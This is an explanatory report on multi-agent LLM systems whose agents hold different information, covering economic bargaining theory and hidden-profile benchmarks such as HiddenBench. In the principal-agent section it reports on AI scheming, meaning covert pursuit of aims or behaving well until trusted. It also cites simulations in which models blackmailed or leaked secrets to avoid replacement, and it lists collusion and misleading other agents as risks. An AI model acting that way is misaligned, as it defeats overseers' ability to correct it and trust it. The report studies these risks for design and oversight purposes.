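# Risks and benefits of multi-agent LLM systems whose agents have different information

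## What it means for AI agents to hold different information

AI agents built on large language models increasingly work with or bargain against other agents, and they seldom all have the same information. One may have read a customer's emails while another has read only the warehouse records. This division can be useful because it lets a group use scattered knowledge without giving all of it to one party. It also causes failures in which agents omit the decisive fact, reveal a secret, or exploit one.

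A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one word fragment at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM with a goal, some tools (a web browser, a file system, a payment account) and the ability to act over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do so by exchanging messages directly or just by using a shared calendar.

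A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The operator is whoever sets up and runs the system in which the agents interact. In a company's internal pipeline, the principal and the operator are usually the same party. In an online marketplace, the platform is the operator, and every buyer and seller is a separate principal.

### What an agent knows

An agent's information comes from what its model learned in training and from its context, which is made up of its prompt, the results its tools return and the messages it receives. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (word fragments) the model uses to generate its next output. Saying that an agent "knows" a fact means that its model learned the fact in training or that the fact is in its context.

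Two copies of one model do not automatically share information. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their underlying model and their scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. If one copy reads a contract, the other does not have its contents until someone sends it the text.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a sharp information boundary between agents in an ordinary product. A main agent can start a subagent to handle part of a job. By default, the subagent receives its own instructions, a task description from the main agent, the project's standing notes and a list of tools, but not the main agent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. A "fork" is an exception, since it receives a copy of the whole conversation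 so far. In either case, only the final message goes back to the main agent. According to Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the main agent may base a decision on a text a twentieth as long as the work behind it.

Private information is any fact that one agent has and at least one other agent in the system lacks. A system whose agents hold different private information has an information asymmetry. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that private information can include a subagent's reasoning and the numerical parameters that drive its behaviour, as well as documents, because a supervising agent usually cannot see either. They argue that this asymmetry is harmless while the agents' aims coincide and their reports are truthful,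 and becomes a problem once aims diverge. But it can do harm even before then, because an honest agent with the right aim can still fail to mention an important fact if nothing in its context shows that other agents lack it.

### Why the information differs

The facts that agents hold often belong to different principals. A shopper's agent has the budget, the shop's agent has the stock and cost figures, and neither principal wants the other to see everything. *Echoing* (2025), a study of conversations between agents for different parties, builds this separation into its test environment, where the agents exchange only natural-language messages and neither has access to the other's tools, results or reasoning.

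In other systems the operator divides the information on purpose. Some operators divide it by role. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent for database migration, whose detailed instructions would clutter the main agent's prompt. Others divide it to limit access, since an agent without access to the payroll database cannot disclose salaries, however it is prompted. Dividing information can help even when none of it is secret, because models recall a given item less accurately as the context grows longer, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

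An asymmetry is unrecognised if the agents have not been told about it; some papers call this "latent". It can arise when someone writes a prompt that assumes background the agent never received, or when agents encounter each other without anyone having planned it. When Reid's team consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, but that assistants working for different employees could encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code. Presumably no one had decided what the assistants should tell each other in these unplanned encounters.

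In many of the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues heard about in their consultations, one agent hands a query to a specialist along with the entire original context, which leaves little room for the two agents' information to differ. There is already more room for this in coding products that run several worker agents in parallel.

### Four cases

Two questions sort most of what follows. Do the agents share an aim? And do they know that their information differs?

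| | The agents know their information differs | The agents do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Two agents each hold half the rules of a puzzle | Four agents plan an evacuation from unequal briefings |
| Different aims | A buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent | Three agents receive incompatible orders for one program |

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle in which two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must place objects in the correct bins. The rules that determine the answer, such as "these two belong in the same row", are split between the agents so that neither can finish alone. Each agent can tell that its partner has rules it lacks, but not which ones. Asking for information or sharing it uses a move, so the hard part is choosing what to say.

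In the evacuation task, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave four agents a choice of three destinations. All four agents read that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. From these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two have facts about a supply truck and a fire that count against the tunnel to East Town. Together, the facts favor North Hill, which also has a driveway. The agents were not told that their briefings differed, and an agent that assumes everyone has the same briefing has little reason to share its own or ask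 about the others.

Haggling, discussed in the next part, is a familiar example of agents having different aims. Each agent knows that the other has a limit it hasn't stated.

The last case can arise within a single company. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language, and did not mention the other two. Each agent's private information was its own instruction. When the agents began to interfere with each other's work, they had no information in their contexts that suggested an innocent explanation, and they took the interference for sabotage.

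*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by something close to the first question, separating miscoordination between agents with the same goal from conflict between agents with different goals. Its remaining category, collusion, covers cooperation that people did not want. The paper treats information asymmetry as a possible cause of both miscoordination and conflict. The older literature gives the second question less attention. In the game theory summarised in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a player with incomplete information still acts on beliefs about what it cannot see. An agent in the right-hand column of the table may have no such beliefs, because it has not registered that anything is missing.

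### The buyer's two numbers

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent that knows its user hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay $1,000 if there were no other way. The $1,000 is the buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay. A seller's reservation price is the least it would accept.

Suppose the seller's figure is $700. If the buyer's agent knew only about the $500, it would turn down every price the seller would accept, and its user would lose a purchase worth $1,000 to them. To represent its user well, the agent also needs the $1,000 figure so it can decide when to accept, counter or walk away.

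If the $700 floor is also the seller's cost, the gains from trade (the buyer's value minus the seller's cost) are $300. At a price of $750, the buyer keeps $250 of that and the seller $50. If the seller's agent also learns that the buyer values the product at $1,000, it can hold out for $990, which leaves the buyer $10. The disclosure moves $240 from the buyer to the seller without increasing the total gains. If the buyer's agent rejects $990 and leaves, the whole $300 is lost.

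Sharing other facts does increase the total. Say the buyer needs the product by Friday and would pay $80 extra for that, and the seller could send it by courier for $20. Courier delivery would add $60 to the total, but neither agent can discover this until one of them mentions Friday. Erdogan and colleagues call finding a better deal "value discovery" and taking a larger share of it "value capture", a distinction that recurs in most of the evidence on bargaining agents.

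The same fact can help agents both find value and capture it. A buyer who says "I need it by Friday" reveals that the courier deal is possible, but also that they have no time to shop around.

The operator can choose a disclosure policy, which is a rule for which facts reach which agent and in how much detail. The operator might give the counterparty (the agent on the other side, or its principal) the exact reservation price, a coarser signal such as whether any price would suit both sides, or nothing. Alternatively, the operator might give the exact figures only to a mediator, a separate agent that sees both sides' private information and proposes terms without revealing it. Even the coarser signal reveals some private information. For example, a seller with a floor of $700 who hears that a deal is possible learns that the buyer will pay at least $700.

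When agents share a goal, none of them can gain a larger share by withholding facts from the others. The case for withholding facts is then much weaker, because it rests on limits on access and the cost of long contexts.

### Possible benefits and harms

Dividing information among agents might bring these benefits:

- Agents can combine facts that none of them holds alone.
- Each agent, and anyone who hijacks it, reaches only the data its task requires.
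- People with different interests can each have an agent that argues their side.
- Agents that have seen different material can catch one another's mistakes.

The first benefit depends on what the agents send each other. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If they share the connector types, they can tell whether the right one arrived. If both types are equally likely and the agents share only their estimates of the probability that the two match, each correctly reports 50 per cent whatever it has seen, so neither learns anything from the other.

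*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) says many multi-agent designs assume that several agents who challenge each other will expose errors that one would miss. But copies of one model with the same context tend to make the same mistake together. Different information is part of what makes a second opinion useful, but it helps little if the agent that is right gives way to the majority.

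The possible harms are more various:

- A decisive fact stays with one agent, and the group decides without it.
- Two agents fail to close a deal that would have left both principals better off.
- An agent learns the other side's limit and uses it to take nearly all the gains.
- Private information reaches a party that should not have it, whether an agent states it or its behaviour gives it away.
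- An agent misleads another that has no means of checking.
- Agents with incompatible instructions mistake each other for attackers and escalate.
- Agents collude, coordinating at customers' expense or against the operator's wishes.
- A supervising agent, or a person, approves a report without seeing the work behind it.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory, the oldest source, works out what self-interested parties will do given what each of them knows. It can therefore distinguish problems that better models would solve from problems caused by incentives. Hammond and colleagues attribute failed bargaining to incentives, because even a very capable party that does not know the other's limit must risk refusal to get a better price. LLM agents may not behave like the parties in the theory.

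In a controlled experiment, a researcher can hold the model, the task and the rules fixed and change only who knows what, so a difference in results has a clear cause. When the agents share an aim, the researcher can also compare the group with a full-information baseline, the result of one agent that has all the facts. But these experiments are artificial. Erdogan and colleagues say that their markets have known values and explicit objectives, which real users may not supply. Findings about the models of 2025 also may not hold for those of late 2026.

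Privacy benchmarks place a secret in an invented scenario and count how often it leaks. They are useful for comparing models and for finding leak routes that nobody had thought to block. Their leak rates are poor estimates of how often real users' secrets leak, because the scenarios are designed to elicit leaks.

Field trials, system logs and incidents involve real users and real consequences. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, about seventy people let agents trade their own belongings. An incident proves that something can happen outside the laboratory but seldom shows how often it happens, and undetected incidents are missing from the record.

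Published guidance records what governments, companies and practitioners currently think prudent. Reid and colleagues draw on the research literature and their industry consultations to set out possible controls for each kind of failure, and leave the choice to the organisation deploying the agents. Such guidance is useful for finding out which controls exist and who can apply them, but testing whether a given control works takes experiments and evidence from real deployments.

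## What economic theory predicts

Economists worked out most of the relevant theory before language models existed. It covers losses that better communication could prevent and losses caused by conflicting interests, which are much harder to prevent.

### One decision-maker

For someone deciding alone, more information never hurts. Suppose a shopkeeper must decide in August whether to order winter coats, and cold and mild winters are equally likely. She would make $60,000 on the coats in a cold winter and lose $40,000 in a mild one. With no forecast, she orders the coats and expects to make $10,000. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, she orders only when it predicts a cold winter, and expects to make $20,000. A perfect forecast raises that to $30,000. A worthless forecast leaves her at $10,000, because she can ignore it.

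Additional information does not harm the shopkeeper because she can ignore it. As Erdogan and colleagues put it, she can still use the strategy she would have used with less information. David Blackwell's 1953 theorem also ranks sources of information. One source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. The forecast that is right four times in five is a perfect forecast reversed one time in five, so no shopkeeper should prefer it to the perfect one, whatever she sells.

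All this assumes that she reads the forecast correctly and that nobody else changes their behaviour because she has it. A language model may misread some of its input, since its recall worsens as its context grows. In a negotiation, other people do react to what she knows.

### Many agents with one aim

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends this reasoning to groups of LLM agents. It models a multi-agent system as a delegated decision network, in which some agents receive outside signals, each agent passes a limited message forward, and the last one decides. The paper proves that the network cannot outperform a central decision-maker who has every outside signal the network receives and is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her probabilities correctly on the evidence. She could apply each agent's rule herself and reach the same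 decision. Adding agents or rounds of discussion therefore improves the best achievable performance only if it brings in new evidence.

The paper also measures how far below the ceiling a network falls. The measure compares the probabilities that someone would hold after seeing all the evidence with those she would hold after seeing only the final message. It uses a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she states her real beliefs. The expected loss is then

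loss = E[D(p_evidence, p_message)]

where D is the measure of distance that goes with the scoring rule and E is the average over cases. For a yes-or-no question and a rule that charges the squared error, D is the squared difference between the two probabilities. Say the full evidence would put the decision-maker at 90 per cent on half of all days and at 10 per cent on the rest, while the message is so vague that she stays at 50. The loss is 0.4 squared, or 0.16, every day.

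Ao and colleagues illustrated this with 200 four-way multiple-choice questions. One copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, answered 90.7 per cent correctly. When a first agent read the question and passed a prose analysis to a second agent that had to answer, accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent. With five agents in the chain it was 22.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy would fall much less in a sensibly designed product, because in this test the later agents never saw the question and the first agent was instructed not to answer it. But the test shows how much accuracy a bad handoff can lose even when no agent has a reason to mislead.

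The form of the message also mattered. On 50 of the questions, chains of three agents scored 58.1 per cent when they passed prose and 75.2 per cent when they passed four probabilities, one for each answer. The first agent in the chain had the entire question, so its probabilities summed up everything relevant. In Chu and Shen's example of the two connectors, sharing probabilities conveyed nothing because each agent had only half of the evidence, and neither half was informative on its own.

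New evidence helped when the model lacked the relevant information. On questions about 200 fictional entities, it scored 24.3 per cent from memory and 82.7 per cent with a lookup tool. On the ordinary questions, access to Wikipedia did not improve its score of 90.7 per cent, presumably because Wikipedia added little to what the model had already learned.

What an agent should report also depends on what the recipient can look up later. Ao and colleagues analyse a case that can be illustrated with a repair firm. The firm has ten technicians, each equally likely to be free or busy, and one spare van parked in one of 1,024 places. An agent inspects everything but can report only ten bits, which is enough for either the technicians' status or the van's location. Suppose about 95 per cent of customers want a particular technician and the rest need the van. If the agent reports the technicians'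 status, about 95 per cent of immediate answers are correct, but finding the van can take up to 1,023 checks, and the average across all customers is about 23. If the agent reports the van's location, only about half of the immediate answers are correct, but a single check settles any remaining case. So the report that gives the most accurate immediate answers can be a poor one for finishing the work. This disadvantage shrinks or disappears if the recipient can easily reread the full record.

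The ideal Bayesian decision-maker doesn't exist, so the practical reasons for dividing information, such as cluttered contexts and limits on access, still hold. Where no single party is allowed to see all the evidence, this ideal is a useful benchmark but can't be put into practice. Rauba and colleagues similarly argue that there would be little reason to delegate if a supervising agent could observe everything without using extra resources.

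In this theory, agents that share a goal incur losses only because some evidence doesn't reach whoever makes the decision, and better messages could in principle recover those losses. If the agents' goals conflict, some losses remain however well they communicate.

### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a used car is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to any buyer. Every car ought to be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 60, only owners who value their cars below 60 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 30 to its owner and 45 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 60. Cutting the price to 40 doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the average falls to 20, which is worth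 30 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p, so no cars sell.

Economists call it adverse selection when the terms on offer attract the wrong part of the population. Buyers who understand this will stay away. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, traced the problem back to horse traders, who must ask themselves when a man wants to sell his horse, "do I really want to buy it?"

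This market would work if the sellers could not tell good cars from bad ones either. An owner would then accept anything over 50, the average value, and a buyer would pay up to 75. It would also work if buyers valued the cars at more than twice what the owners did, since the average car on offer would then be worth more to them than its price. The market fails because sellers know more than buyers and the gains from trade are only moderate. An agent that sells a dataset it has read to an agent that cannot inspect it is in the same position as the owner of the car.

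### Hidden prices

Trade can also fail when both sides can see exactly what is for sale and the only secrets are their reservation prices. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller who each know their own value for an object and not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. They proved that no set of bargaining rules can then have all of these properties:

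- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

The honesty condition also covers ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, because of the revelation principle. In an equilibrium of a bargaining game, neither party can gain by changing only their own strategy. For any such equilibrium, a trusted mediator could collect both parties' true values in confidence, play their strategies for them and reach the same result. So if no honest mediator can achieve efficient trade, haggling can't either.

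The arithmetic is easiest when the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, which is the chance that the seller's value is lower. To keep buyers honest, a buyer's expected gain must rise at the rate v as v rises. Otherwise some buyers would do better by reporting a slightly different value. If a buyer with value 0 gains nothing, a buyer with value v must therefore expect to gain v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain an average of 1/6. Honesty on both sides therefore requires total expected gains of 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average. Someone else would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite derive. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, explains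 more generally that honesty requires giving each party all of the gains from trade, which adds up to twice the gains available.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple auction of this kind. The buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. With values from 0 to 1, in one equilibrium a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

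If both values range from $0 to $1,000, the buyer from the previous part, who would pay up to $1,000, bids $750. A seller whose minimum is $700 asks for about $717, and they trade at about $733. A seller whose minimum is $800 asks for about $783, and there is no deal, although a deal would have created $200 in value.

Trade would be worthwhile for 50 per cent of all possible pairs but takes place for only 28 per cent. The gains realised average 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. The share of gains lost is much smaller than the share of deals lost because the deals that fail would have gained little. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary and unsubsidised bargaining game does better in this setting. The other 16 per cent is lost because both sides have private information, and cleverer negotiators could not recover it while still playing an equilibrium.

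A broker who seeks a profit makes the loss larger. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker who controls the exchange profits most by allowing trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Total gains then fall to 1/12, half of what is possible. A company that runs a marketplace for agents could be in the same position if it earns its money from the trades it arranges.

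The theorem has limits, some of them useful to designers. It can fail if each party's value can take only a few discrete levels. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, for whom a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Losses per person also shrink towards zero as more buyers and sellers join the market. Two partners who each own half of an object can sometimes divide it efficiently, because neither knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling. It is still an open question when efficient trade is possible in more complex cases, and Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study the case of two parties and two assets in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

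Another practical answer is a posted price. The operator sets the price and the parties can only accept or reject it, so neither gains by bluffing. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the full-information gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a price of 1/2 realises 1/8, or three quarters of the full-information gains. This is close to what the best possible game achieves, and a posted price is much simpler.

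The theorem would not apply to a mediator that could read both sides' true limits from records instead of asking for them. This is technically easy with LLM agents, since the limits may be in their prompts. But a principal who expects a mediator to read the prompt has a reason to misstate the limit there in their own favor, so the original problem recurs when the prompt is written.

### What talk can convey

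Most of what bargainers say is cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct reward or penalty for the sender and that nobody can check. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much such messages can convey when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

Suppose a contractor knows how many hours a job needs, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The client wants to pay for exactly that many hours, but the contractor wants to be paid for 10 more. If the client believed exact reports, a contractor with a 30-hour job would say 40, so the client can't rely on them. The contractor can still credibly report whether the job is "small" (under 30 hours) or "large" (over 30). The client then does best to pay for 15 hours or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A contractor with a 30-hour job would like 40, which is 25 away from both, so contractors with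 shorter jobs prefer 15, those with longer jobs prefer 65, and neither group gains by misreporting.

With a smaller bias, the parties can use more distinct messages. If b is the bias as a fraction of the range, an equilibrium with N distinct messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. Its last column shows how much of the client's original uncertainty remains, measured as variance (the average squared error of the best guess).

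| Contractor's bias, in hours | Most messages that can carry meaning | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% |
| 10 | 2 | 37% |
| 25 or more | 1 | 100% |

If the contractor sends the same message whatever it knows, the client learns nothing from it. This happens well before the two parties' interests are opposed, and even a bias of one hour in a hundred rules out a precise report. These results describe the most informative equilibria, and there is always another in which the client ignores everything the contractor says. Experiments on lying between language models, described later, test whether the models roughly follow this pattern.

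Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that facts the listener can check, by contrast, tend to come out even when nobody has to reveal them. In the used-car example, suppose each owner can show a free inspection certificate that no one can forge. Buyers at first assume that an owner who shows nothing has an average car, with a quality of 50, so every owner with a better car shows the certificate. The remaining cars average 25, so owners of cars above 25 show theirs too, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until buyers assume that an owner who shows nothing has the worst possible car. All the cars can then sell at prices that reflect their quality, so the market no longer collapses.

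This depends on demanding conditions: the certificate must cost little, buyers must trust it, and they must know that the owner has one. If some owners really have no certificate, owners of bad cars can withhold theirs and claim to have none either. An operator may therefore achieve more by giving agents a way to prove their claims than by instructing them to be truthful.

By the same logic, the option to disclose can harm privacy. If a buyer's agent can prove its budget, the buyers with the smallest budgets gain by doing so, because a seller will not hold out for money they don't have. Sellers will then assume that an agent that declines has more to spend. Buyers who would rather keep their budgets private can therefore feel pressure to disclose them, even if the operator describes disclosure as voluntary.

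### When disclosure does harm

Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in the 1970s that a true and public fact can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth $100, and a storm will destroy one of the crops, with equal chances for each. They can agree to split whatever survives, which guarantees each of them $50. But if a perfect forecast reveals whose crop will be destroyed before the farmers have signed the agreement, the other farmer has no reason to sign. With such a forecast coming, each farmer faces an even chance of $100 or nothing instead of a guaranteed $50.

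The forecast has removed the opportunity to insure, which hurts anyone who dislikes risk, even though the size of the harvest is unchanged. If a farmer's satisfaction grows with the square root of money, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the same to her as a certain $25. The agreement would have guaranteed her $50, so she has lost half its value. The forecast would have done no harm if it had arrived after the farmers signed. An operator deciding whether to show an insurer's agent a customer's latest test results therefore also has to consider when to show them.

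Full information doesn't guarantee trade either. Suppose the buyer who would pay up to $1,000 and the seller who would accept no less than $700 know each other's limits. Under Chatterjee and Samuelson's rules, each names one price and can't revise it. If both name $850, they trade, and neither would gain by naming a different price. The same is true of any other price between $700 and $1,000. But if the buyer bids $600 and the seller asks for $1,100, they don't trade, and again neither would gain by changing price alone. To close the deal, the buyer would have to overpay or the seller would have to sell at a loss.

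There are also equilibria in which the parties choose their prices at random. Suppose each side tosses a coin to choose between a modest price that would give it a quarter of the $300 at stake and a bold price that would give it three quarters. If one party does this, the other can do no better than to do the same. A quarter of the time, both choose the bold price and do not trade. On average they realise $225 of the $300, or 75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent of the possible gains in the best equilibrium of the earlier example with secret values.

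In these cases, the parties have no agreed way to choose among many acceptable prices. Another round of offers can help, as can a convention such as splitting the difference. Disclosing more about what the good is worth to each side does not settle the choice, and it may encourage each side to aim for the worst price the other would accept. Erdogan and colleagues found that some language models lost auction trades under full disclosure, as the part on bargaining experiments describes.

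### Agents as employees

A supervisor that delegates work has a problem related to that of the traders discussed so far. Economists study it as the relation between a principal and an agent. "Principal" is used more broadly in this context than elsewhere in this report, and includes a supervising LLM that assigns work to subagents.

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse multi-agent LLM systems in these terms, and they distinguish two kinds of hidden information. Adverse selection arises when the principal cannot tell what an agent is like before delegating, as when an employer cannot tell a capable applicant from one who merely interviews well. Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does afterwards, as when the employer cannot see how hard the new employee works.

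The paper's example of moral hazard is a gold mine. A find is worth $2,000 to the owner and an ordinary result $500. The chance of a find is two-thirds if the worker works hard and one-third if the worker slacks, but the owner sees only the result. With a fixed wage the worker slacks, and the owner can expect $1,000 at best. If the owner instead pays $100 for a find and nothing otherwise, the worker has a reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The effort costs the worker only $10, so on the paper's figures any bonus over $30 would be enough. Paying for results makes it matter less that the owner can't observe effort.

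Rauba and colleagues apply the same distinction to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its principal does not share. A deployed agent that secretly works against its instructions is a case of moral hazard. A model that behaves well until it has earned trust or access, intending to use them later, is a case of adverse selection. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. Monitoring and rewarding results address hidden actions. The principal needs screening to address hidden types, meaning tests that a badly aligned model could not easily pass by behaving well temporarily.

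These remedies may not work on LLM agents, because they rely on the stable interests that people have and LLM agents may lack. Rauba and colleagues consider a related worry, that even humans are not the rational maximisers described in textbooks. They answer that rationality is a deliberate simplification, and that it suits LLM agents better than people because developers train the agents to optimise an objective.

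That answer is only partly convincing. Training on an objective shapes how a model behaves, but the trained model may not value that objective or work harder for a bonus. The paper also cites simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Those results show that a situation can give a model an aim that conflicts with its principal's. An incentive scheme would need the model to keep that aim from one task to the next, and the simulations don't establish that it does.

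Much of the framework still applies despite this objection. In the formal version that Rauba and colleagues use, the designer of a mechanism chooses one rule that limits which outcomes are possible and another that attaches rewards or penalties to them. Rewards work only on an agent that cares about them, whereas limits work on any agent, including one whose aims are confused or change with every prompt. For example, a subagent that cannot send payments will not misspend money, whatever its aims. The more designers doubt that they know the interests of LLM agents, the more they should rely on limiting and checking what the agents do.

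### Where the theory stops

The bargaining results above assume an equilibrium, in which each party correctly anticipates how the other will behave. People often don't, at least when a game is new to them. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, re-examines these results for traders who reason only a step or two ahead.

In Crawford's simplest case, each trader expects the other to name a price at random. The best bid for a buyer with value v is then 2v/3, slightly less than in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium, and sellers ask for slightly more. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, and they realise gains of 1/12, half of what is possible. Traders who reason one step further, and expect the other side to behave this way, bid less aggressively and realise more than the equilibrium gains of 9/64. The outcome can therefore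 be better or worse than the standard prediction even if the rules and each trader's information stay the same. Crawford finds that a designer who cannot tell how traders will reason, and wants rules that encourage honesty, can use only posted prices, because an honest answer to a posted price is best whatever a trader believes about the other side.

Nobody can predict how many steps ahead a given language model will reason, and the number may change with the prompt or the next version of the model. Hao and colleagues describe one attempt to adapt the theory, in which an agent's strategy is the choice of a prompt to guide its reasoning. The stable outcomes of that game can differ from those of the classical game. Erdogan and colleagues treat the effect of disclosure on LLM agents as an empirical question.

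A more basic assumption is that a party reveals its secret only when doing so benefits it. A buyer in these models would not reveal its price limit just because the seller asked politely. A language model trained to be helpful might, and it might also refuse a good offer because it was prompted to be tough.

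## Experiments in which agents share a goal but not the facts

In theory, having different information harms agents that share a goal only when some of the evidence is left out of the decision. Experiments can measure how much is left out in practice. Most use a task that social psychologists devised to study committees.

### The hidden profile

In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in a group knows favor a wrong answer, and the facts known to only one member each reveal the right one. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, while Candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. Every judge knows A's three bad points and B's three good ones. The other twelve facts favor A, but they are divided among the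 judges, so each judge knows only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones. Each judge therefore knows two good points and three bad ones about A, and three good and two bad about B. All three prefer B, and comparing their conclusions would only make them more confident.

Discussion favors facts that everyone knows, because more people can bring them up. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know then comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. A meta-analysis of 65 studies, summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that human groups whose members have different facts are eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all have every fact.

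### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues adapted the design for LLM agents in HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The evacuation task described earlier is one of the tasks. Seven of its eleven facts are shared, and each of the other four is held by only one agent.

| Fact | Who has it | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City | All four agents | West City is reachable |
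| West City's hotels are ready, with supplies | All four | West City is a good choice |
| A tunnel leads to East Town | All four | East Town is reachable |
| East Town offers shelter and volunteers | All four | East Town is a good choice |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill | All four | North Hill is reachable |
| North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy | All four | North Hill is a poor choice |
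| A mudslide blocks the walking trails | All four | North Hill is harder to reach |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 | The bridge is still open |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 | Little, unless the river is already high |
| The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Agent 3 | Supplies may be near |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 | Supplies will be late |

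The private facts have to be combined in pairs. A high river and a release of water together mean that the bridge will flood. A truck on its way to the tunnel and a fire blocking the truck together mean that the tunnel route is probably closed. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. None of the four facts looks decisive alone, so an agent can easily fail to see that its own fact is worth mentioning.

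Li's team designed three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments on people. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote 200 more, and the team kept 57 of them. A task qualified only if single agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

The researchers ran 15 models on every task ten times and measured the proportion of agents that chose correctly after the discussion. The average was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Nearly all the tasks have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. Before the discussion, the shared facts had misled the agents into scoring between 8% and 22%, depending on the model. Discussion raised the average score, but not above chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, still 31 points below its score with all the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5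 Nano did not improve with discussion.

For comparison, the team recruited 96 people, who worked in groups of four on three of the tasks in a 15-minute group chat. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, and people with all the facts scored 60.4%. On the same tasks, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, and the model scored 73.3% with all the facts. The people were worse at reasoning from the complete evidence but better at pooling it, since discussion closed a little over half of the gap between their initial accuracy and their accuracy with all the facts, compared with less than a third for the model. The comparison is rough because it rests on 24 groups of people. They also earned a bonus if their whole group chose correctly, which may have encouraged them to agree early.

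### More rounds, more agents and better instructions

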